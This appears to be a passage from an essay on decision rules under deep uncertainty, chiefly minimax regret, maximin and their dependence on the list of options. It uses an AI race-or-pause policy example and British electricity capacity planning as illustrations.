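A defender could make the same move and say that racing when a pause was possible is a different option from racing when it wasn't. But if every change of menu creates new options, no choices could violate the contraction condition. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses a stricter test, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. A minister could reasonably care whether a disaster was avoidable, perhaps because voters would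 blame the government. In that case the payoff of racing should be lower when a pause is available, and any decision rule could take this into account. Blame from voters would be a weak reason if the disaster were extinction, because no voters would survive.

Kalai and colleagues consider a looser kind of explanation, in which people use different rankings for different menus. Two rankings are enough for the AI example, one for pairs of options and one for the full list. But Kalai and colleagues prove that two rankings can explain any pattern of choices among three options, so the explanation would fit whatever the choices had been.

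Now suppose a rival government says it is willing to negotiate a verified pause. This could be evidence that its researchers have seen something alarming, which would make the hazardous state, H, more likely. If the other two states are equally likely, slowing has a higher expected value than racing once the probability of H exceeds about 45 percent, so news that raised it from 30 to 50 percent would justify slowing instead of racing if the talks failed. The offer might instead show only that the rival keeps its agreements. With these payoffs, that would slightly strengthen the case for racing over slowing, because slowing loses more in the benign state than in the one where rivals cheat.

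To tell whether the offer matters as information or only as a comparison, we can imagine that the rival withdraws it. What the government learned about the danger would still be true, and would have mattered just as much coming from an intelligence report. Minimax regret gets this backwards, because it uses no probabilities and so ignores alarming news that neither rules out a state nor changes a payoff. But the offer itself moves the advice from racing to slowing, and withdrawing the offer moves the advice back to racing if the government stops comparing its options with the lost pause.

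The offer could also change what racing means, as with the last apple. Racing after turning down a treaty may offend a rival when racing without an offer would not. If this lowered racing's payoff in the benign state from 100 to 94, the maximum regret would be 40 for racing and 39 for slowing, even with the pause left out of the comparison, so a diplomatic loss of 6 points would be enough to justify the switch. A government that changes course when a treaty becomes possible should be able to say which payoff or belief has changed. If it can't, the new advice comes from the comparison alone and is only as good as the case for measuring regret that way.

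### What each rule has to give up

In *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in a book in 1954), the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a good rule might satisfy and worked out which rules satisfy them. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates and extends the results. Maximin and minimax regret both rank all the options on a menu without cycles, rank one option above another if it is better in every state, and give the same advice if someone relabels the states or splits one into two identical ones.

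Minimax regret violates menu independence, which maximin satisfies, but it satisfies the independence axiom for lotteries, which maximin violates. Under this axiom, if A is better than B, then a 50 percent chance of A and otherwise C is better than a 50 percent chance of B and otherwise C. Stoye (2011), in *Statistical decisions under ambiguity*, finds that this axiom selects minimax regret over maximin.

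The choice between racing and a permanent ban shows a drawback of maximin. Maximin recommends the ban, while minimax regret recommends racing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a court will strike down whatever the government decides and impose a strict fallback policy, which is worth 20 if full speed is safe and 90 if it is dangerous.

| Government's decision | Average payoff if safe | Average payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
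|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 60 | 45 | 45 | 20 |
| Permanent ban | 30 | 65 | 30 | 30 |

Maximin now recommends racing, although the fallback is the same whatever the government decides. Minimax regret still recommends racing, because the fallback cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from another, leaving every regret half as large. So maximin's advice can depend on an outcome that the government can't affect, just as minimax regret's can depend on an option that the government rejects.

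Puppe and Schlag show that each rule satisfies a weaker version of the condition it violates. Minimax regret is unaffected by new options that are not uniquely the best in any state, and maximin is unaffected by a fallback with the same payoff in every state. Together with the shared conditions, these properties single out each rule, provided that the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every outcome in a dangerous world were worse than every outcome in a safe one, the same conditions would also permit a rule under which the dangerous world had no effect on the choice. Someone who thinks that a dangerous world ends badly whatever anybody does can't rely on these results to choose between the rules.

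Treating all states as equally likely and maximising expected value satisfies both menu independence and the independence axiom. Chernoff's own conditions led him to this rule. He later recalled that this had seemed to mean there could be no objective way of doing science, and that he held the results back for a few years.

Using equal odds makes the advice depend on how people divide up the states. Equal odds favour racing in the three-state example, but if an analyst splits the hazardous state into two kinds of accident with the same payoffs, they favour the pause, with expected values of 57.5 for the pause, about 44 for slowing and 40 for racing. An official who couldn't influence the decision by changing the list of options could therefore still do so by redividing the states.

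Gustafsson proves that some such problem is unavoidable. The proof needs only three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If A and B are the only options, and 2a and 2b are treated as a single state, then A and B are mirror images, so someone who knows nothing about the states should rank the two options equally. If splitting a state makes no difference, they are still equal after the split, and if adding an option makes no difference, they are still equal once C is available. B and C are also mirror images, with states 1 and 2b swapped, so they are equal too, and therefore A and C are equal. But C is better than A in state 2a and just as good in the others, so C should rank above A.

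Every rule must therefore violate at least one of these requirements. Assigning equal odds to the states gives different answers when states are split. Maximin ranks A and C equally because both have a worst payoff of 1. Minimax regret also ranks them equally unless the decision maker removes dominated options first. Even then, its ranking depends on the menu, because B beats A when C is available but ties with A when C is not.

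Nehring quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1960 conclusion that every proposed principle "contradicts at least one reasonable axiom". In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) considers eight properties and similarly reports that none of the commonly used rules satisfies them all.

Chernoff thought menu dependence unacceptable, but Nehring thinks that giving up independence is the greater mistake and that menu dependence is a natural result of not knowing the probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses menu dependence in people's choices to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. Nehring's position is quite attractive for one person deciding alone. But menu dependence is probably more troublesome in a public decision about AI than he allows, because an interested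 party can propose or block an option much more easily than it can create a random fallback.

### Precaution has the same difficulty

Stewart gives slowing AI research as an example of deep uncertainty, because it might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. Many people apply the precautionary principle to such cases. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the principle are incoherent, and critics replied that his proofs assume people can compare every pair of options.

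Stewart shows that the conflict remains without that assumption. One version of the principle rules out an option if it is sufficiently more likely than its alternative to end in catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. Accepting even one such option for its benefits contradicts this version. The proof doesn't rely on the contraction condition either, so supporters of precaution can't avoid the conflict by letting their choices depend on the menu.

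As an alternative, Stewart considers using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The decision maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. This compromise is appealing, but the choice can still depend on rejected options.

The earlier choice between pausing from the start, building and then pausing, and building throughout shows how. Pausing from the start has a payoff of 0 if AI is safe and 25 if it is dangerous. The corresponding payoffs are 10 and 10 for building and then pausing, and 20 and 5 for building throughout. Suppose every probability of danger counts as reasonable. With all three plans available, building and then pausing never has the highest expected value, so it drops out, and the government builds throughout because 5 is a better worst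 payoff than 0. If pausing from the start isn't available, building and then pausing has the highest expected value whenever the probability of danger is above two thirds, so it stays in and is chosen because its worst payoff is 10 rather than 5. Minimax regret reverses in the opposite direction, choosing building and then pausing when all three plans are available and building throughout when pausing from the start isn't.

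## Ways to limit the dependence

Someone who wants to keep minimax regret, but doesn't want rejected options to change its advice, can measure regret against a fixed benchmark or add some information about probabilities. They can also run the calculation on several lists of options and report where the results differ. Each remedy has a drawback, and electricity planning in Great Britain gives some idea of how they work in practice.

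### Fixing the comparison set

Halpern and Leung measure regret against a fixed comparison set so that a decision maker keeps to her plans. This also restores the contraction condition. Each option has the same maximum regret on every menu, so an option with the lowest maximum regret still has the lowest after other options are removed from the menu.

In the three-state example, a comparison set containing all three options gives a maximum regret of 50 for slowing, 60 for the conditional pause and 90 for racing. If the pause becomes unavailable but stays in the comparison set, slowing still has a lower maximum regret than racing, which is why the money pump fails.

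But somebody has to choose the comparison set. In the next table, all three options are available in every row, and only the comparison set differs.

| Comparison set | Race | Slow | Conditional pause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Slow | 40 | 45 | 60 | Race |
| Slow, Conditional pause | 90 | 50 | 40 | Conditional pause |
| Race, Conditional pause | 90 | 50 | 60 | Slow |
| All three | 90 | 50 | 60 | Slow |

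(An option outside the set can have a negative regret. In the first row, the pause's regret in H is −50, because it does better there than either racing or slowing.)

Whoever fixes the set can therefore obtain any of the three recommendations, as can an official who draws up the menu. They fix it only once, though, perhaps before anyone has estimated the payoffs. That helps against a rival who keeps changing its offers, but not against an official who already knows which set leads to which result.

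A fixed set also goes out of date. If engineers find a much better way to verify a pause, leaving it out of the comparison ignores a gain the government could make, but adding it means the set is no longer fixed. The set may also contain a pause that was never possible, as with the failed talks.

### Comparing with everything conceivable

Nobody would need to argue about what belongs in the set if it contained every conceivable option. Unfortunately, this turns minimax regret into maximin.

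Suppose the set is so rich that the best payoff is the same number, K, in every state. The regret of option a in state s is then K − u(a, s). This is largest where a's payoff is smallest, so

maximum regret of a = K − (worst payoff of a)

The option with the smallest maximum regret is therefore the one with the highest worst payoff, which is what maximin recommends.

No single policy has to work in every state for this to happen. In the three-state example, racing already has a payoff of 100 in B. Somebody could add a perfectly timed pause worth 100 in H and a crash programme worth 100 in R, each worth 0 in the other two states. Neither would be chosen, but K would be 100, and the maximum regrets would be 100 for racing, 60 for slowing and 100 for the original pause.

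Minimax regret still advises slowing, so the loss is easier to see in the choice between racing and a permanent ban. In that choice, following an imperfect safety test had a maximum regret of only 6. Its average payoff was 36 if full speed is dangerous. If the best conceivable payoff is 100 in both states, its maximum regret rises to 64, while a ban that ignores the test has a maximum regret of 60. The longer list therefore removes one of Savage's reasons for preferring minimax regret to maximin.

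A defender could reply that even the best conceivable policy would do worse in a dangerous world than in a safe one, in which case the two rules can still differ. But the government should follow the test only if the best conceivable payoff against dangerous AI is below 96, and nobody could estimate the value of an imaginary policy that precisely.

Anderson and Zachary give some evidence that the lost feature is worth having. They simulated choices among three options with random costs between 0 and 1 in each of two equally likely scenarios. Maximin, which here picks the option with the lowest worst-case cost, led to an average cost of 0.343. Minimax regret reduced this to 0.329, close to the 0.325 achieved by minimising expected cost. The simulation assumes even odds, so it provides little evidence about cases where one scenario is much more likely than the other.

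Anderson and Zachary also suggest comparing each option with the median payoff in each state instead of the best. One invented option with an enormous payoff would then have much less influence, but in the three-state example, adding the pause still moves the advice from racing to slowing. With only racing and slowing, the median is the midpoint between their payoffs, and the maximum regret is 20 for racing and 22.5 for slowing. Adding the pause raises racing's maximum regret to 40 and lowers slowing's to 0.

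Measuring regret against the median also creates a new problem, because an official could influence the choice by adding a plainly bad option. Suppose the pause were worth only 10 in H, so that slowing was better in every state. Adding this pause changes nothing under ordinary minimax regret. But when regret is measured against the median, adding it makes the maximum regret 10 for racing and 0 for slowing, which again reverses the advice.

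### Adding weights or limited probabilities

Another approach is to reduce the influence of scenarios that seem less likely. Consultants have proposed that Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) multiply the regret in each scenario by a weight before finding the largest.

Dent and colleagues object that they can find no theory of probability that leads to this rule, and that choosing the weights takes as much subjective judgement as choosing probabilities. The weighted rule still depends on the list of options. Suppose the government gives H a weight of 0.6 and the other two states a weight of 1. Without the pause on the list, the maximum weighted regret is 24 for racing and 45 for slowing, so the government races. With the pause on the list, it is 54 for racing, 45 for slowing and 60 for the pause, so the government slows.

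If we turn these weights into probabilities by dividing each by their total, H has a probability of about 23 percent, and racing has an expected value of about 62, against 46 for slowing. So the weights don't work as probabilities would. Reducing the weight on H doesn't change the advice until the weight falls below 0.5, when the reversal disappears.

Anderson and Zachary's main proposal uses only a few real probabilities. Planners choose some core scenarios and attach more extreme ones to each, assuming that an extreme scenario is no more likely than its core scenario. They then calculate each option's expected regret under every set of probabilities that fits this ordering, and choose the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. Halpern and Leung call this kind of rule minimax expected regret.

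Suppose the government treats B as the core scenario, with H and R each no more likely than B. The next table compares this with a looser assumption that allows H to be up to twice as likely as B.

| Limit on H | Menu | Race | Slow | Conditional pause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more likely than B | Race, Slow | 20 | 45 | not offered | Race |
| No more likely than B | All three | 45 | 47.5 | 55 | Race |
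| At most twice as likely as B | Race, Slow | 26.7 | 45 | not offered | Race |
| At most twice as likely as B | All three | 60 | 48.3 | 55 | Slow |

The stricter limit prevents the reversal because racing has a higher expected value than slowing under every set of probabilities the limit allows. Racing therefore also has the lower expected regret under each of them, whatever else is on the menu, so its highest expected regret is lower too. In general, changing the menu can't reverse the ranking of two options if one has the higher expected value under every permitted set of probabilities.

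This makes the remedy reliable but somewhat disappointing, because in such cases the probabilities alone are enough to choose between the two options. Once H can be more than 1.125 times as likely as B, the probabilities are no longer enough, and the reversal returns. For AI, people also disagree about the ordering itself. Someone who thinks racing will probably lead to catastrophe won't agree to treat catastrophe as an extreme variation on a benign world.

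### Reporting where the advice changes

A government could instead accept that the advice depends on the list of options and find out how much. Analysts already do something similar with scenarios. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making, a method for problems where people can't agree on a forecast. Analysts test each strategy against a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions that matter to the choice, and use the results to design strategies that can adapt. Lempert uses the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

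Analysts can apply minimax regret to every menu of options that an informed person might defend and report what it recommends on each. In the example with racing, a permanent ban and "later", the rule recommends "later" on every menu that includes it, so a minister could rely on that advice without deciding whether the ban is a serious option. In the three-state example, the rule recommends slowing on only one of the three menus that include it, so the minister should know that this recommendation is fragile.

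Comparing the advice across different lists of options shows which disagreements matter, though it doesn't produce a single answer and people can still argue over which lists are defensible. If the advice changes only when a pause is feasible, it makes sense to study whether rivals could verify a pause before spending more time on the exact payoff of slowing.

Analysts can also vary the probabilities. Palmer and colleagues recommend this approach, called robust Bayesian analysis, for planning Britain's electricity network. In their original example, before they changed any costs, the winning combination of reinforcements had the lowest expected cost for 99.4 percent of the probability assignments they tried. For the rest, its expected cost was within £50,000 of the lowest.

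In the three-state AI example, if we count all combinations of probabilities equally, racing has the highest expected value for about 60.5 percent of them, pausing for 38 percent and slowing for only 1.5 percent. Minimax regret still recommends slowing. Someone drawn to slowing as a compromise might want to know this before choosing it.

Choosing the option with the highest of these percentages would bring back the dependence on the menu. Suppose we add a second version of racing, worth 99 in B, 0 in H and 61 in R. The two versions split racing's share, with about 30 percent each, and the pause now comes first with about 38 percent. The percentages also don't show how bad a wrong choice would be. The winner in the electricity example was never far behind, but racing is 90 points worse than the pause if H is certain. It is therefore more useful to report which probabilities favour each option,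 and how much worse the others would be, than to count the wins.

### Least worst regret in Britain

Each year, Britain's electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure for a future winter. Too little could cause blackouts, and too much would waste money. The operator chooses the amount by applying least worst regret across several scenarios for supply and demand, a method it has also used for grid reinforcements.

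The 2015 report used 19 scenarios and variations for the winter of 2019–20, and assumed costs of £17,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand and £49,000 a year per megawatt of capacity. Zachary found that the capacity minimax regret selected, 47.8 gigawatts, depended on just two of the 19, a variation with low demand and one with a cold winter. Buying more capacity increases the regret if demand is low, and buying less increases it if the winter is cold. The rule selects the capacity at which these two regrets are equal. The other 17 could change without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than these two.

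Zachary proves that two scenarios are always enough to determine the minimax regret choice when the decision is a single quantity and costs have the usual bowl shape. Planners who avoid choosing probabilities therefore have to choose the extreme scenarios very carefully. Minimax regret did little harm in this case, since giving equal probabilities to the main scenarios, or to all 19, led to similar recommendations, between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts. But the recommendations agreed because the cost curves had nearly the same shape and the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the extremes, and AI policy is unlikely to meet either condition.

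The choice of scenarios can matter even more when the decision is about separate projects rather than a single quantity. In Anderson and Zachary's example with three projects and five scenarios, the rule recommends building nothing, but leaving out any one scenario changes the advice.

| Scenario left out | Projects recommended | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 |
| A | X and Y | 6 |
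| B | X, Y and Z | 6 |
| C | X and Z | 8 |
| D | Y | 4 |
| E | Z | 8 |

Keeping the list of options fixed would not be enough to make the advice stable, because an interested party could try to remove a scenario instead.

The result can also depend on whether planners consider projects together. In another example from Anderson and Zachary, each of two identical projects has a maximum regret of 3 if the planner builds it and 4 if not, so a planner who considers them separately builds both. When the planner considers them together, the maximum regret is 8 for building neither, 4 for building one and 6 for building both, so the planner builds only one. A government could likewise adopt two AI safety measures if it assessed them separately, but only one if it assessed them as a package.

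British planners have been moving away from the rule, but least worst regret still contributes to their capacity targets, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). For the winter of 2027–28, the operator added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to reach its recommendation of 5.0 gigawatts for the final auction. The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc. It said the operator now puts more of the uncertainty into statistical simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios for the regret calculation. The panel wants a clearer plan for a fully probabilistic method.

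For new transmission lines, NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) uses cost-benefit analysis based on one chosen path for the energy system, followed by sensitivity analysis. Ofgem, the energy regulator, accepts this methodology subject to two conditions in its *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. Using a single path removes the dependence on rejected options, because with only one state the best option always has zero regret. But it also leaves most of the uncertainty out of the main calculation, which would make it a poor solution for AI, where people disagree mainly about which state is true.

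### How far the precedent applies to AI

Electricity planners can correct many of their mistakes. The government buys most of its capacity about four years ahead and can buy more a year ahead, when it knows more about demand and which power stations will be ready. The losses are also limited, since even a serious blackout ends and planners can put a price on unmet demand. Because they plan for many winters, it makes sense for them to care about average cost. If racing on AI leads to catastrophe, a government may have no later chance to do better.

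Averages are less persuasive when there is only one attempt, which may be a reason to use minimax regret on AI. But the rule then depends most heavily on the payoffs in the worst states, which are the hardest to estimate. In the 2015 capacity calculation, planners could at least check the severity of a cold winter against weather records, but there are no comparable records for losing control of a superintelligence.

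The case for switching to probabilities is also weaker for AI than for the electricity network. Dent and colleagues recommend robust Bayesian analysis for the network because they think its possible futures are well enough understood and its options clearly enough defined. They accept that other methods may be necessary when people can't foresee important events or agree on their probabilities, and AI seems much closer to that situation. Even so, analysts can try a wide range of probabilities without endorsing any of them.

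Another difference is that the options are known when the decision is how many gigawatts to buy. In 2015, the operator considered 19 levels of capacity, one suited to each scenario, and Zachary found that allowing every level in between changed the answer by only 0.1 gigawatts. AI policies don't lie along a single scale, so nobody can complete the list by filling in the gaps.

The institutions around the calculation may be easier to copy than the calculation itself. The panel that advises the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has published a review every year since 2014, and it openly considers the operator's incentives. The operator would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays nothing for excess capacity, so the panel expects it to err on the side of buying too much. Reviewers of AI policy could likewise examine the incentives of the companies and campaigners who propose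 options.

NESO also lets outsiders propose additions to the network before a deadline and asks network owners to submit the options they have ruled out along with the ones they support. A government deciding on AI could similarly publish the options it left out, its reasons for leaving out each one, and minimax regret's advice with that option included.
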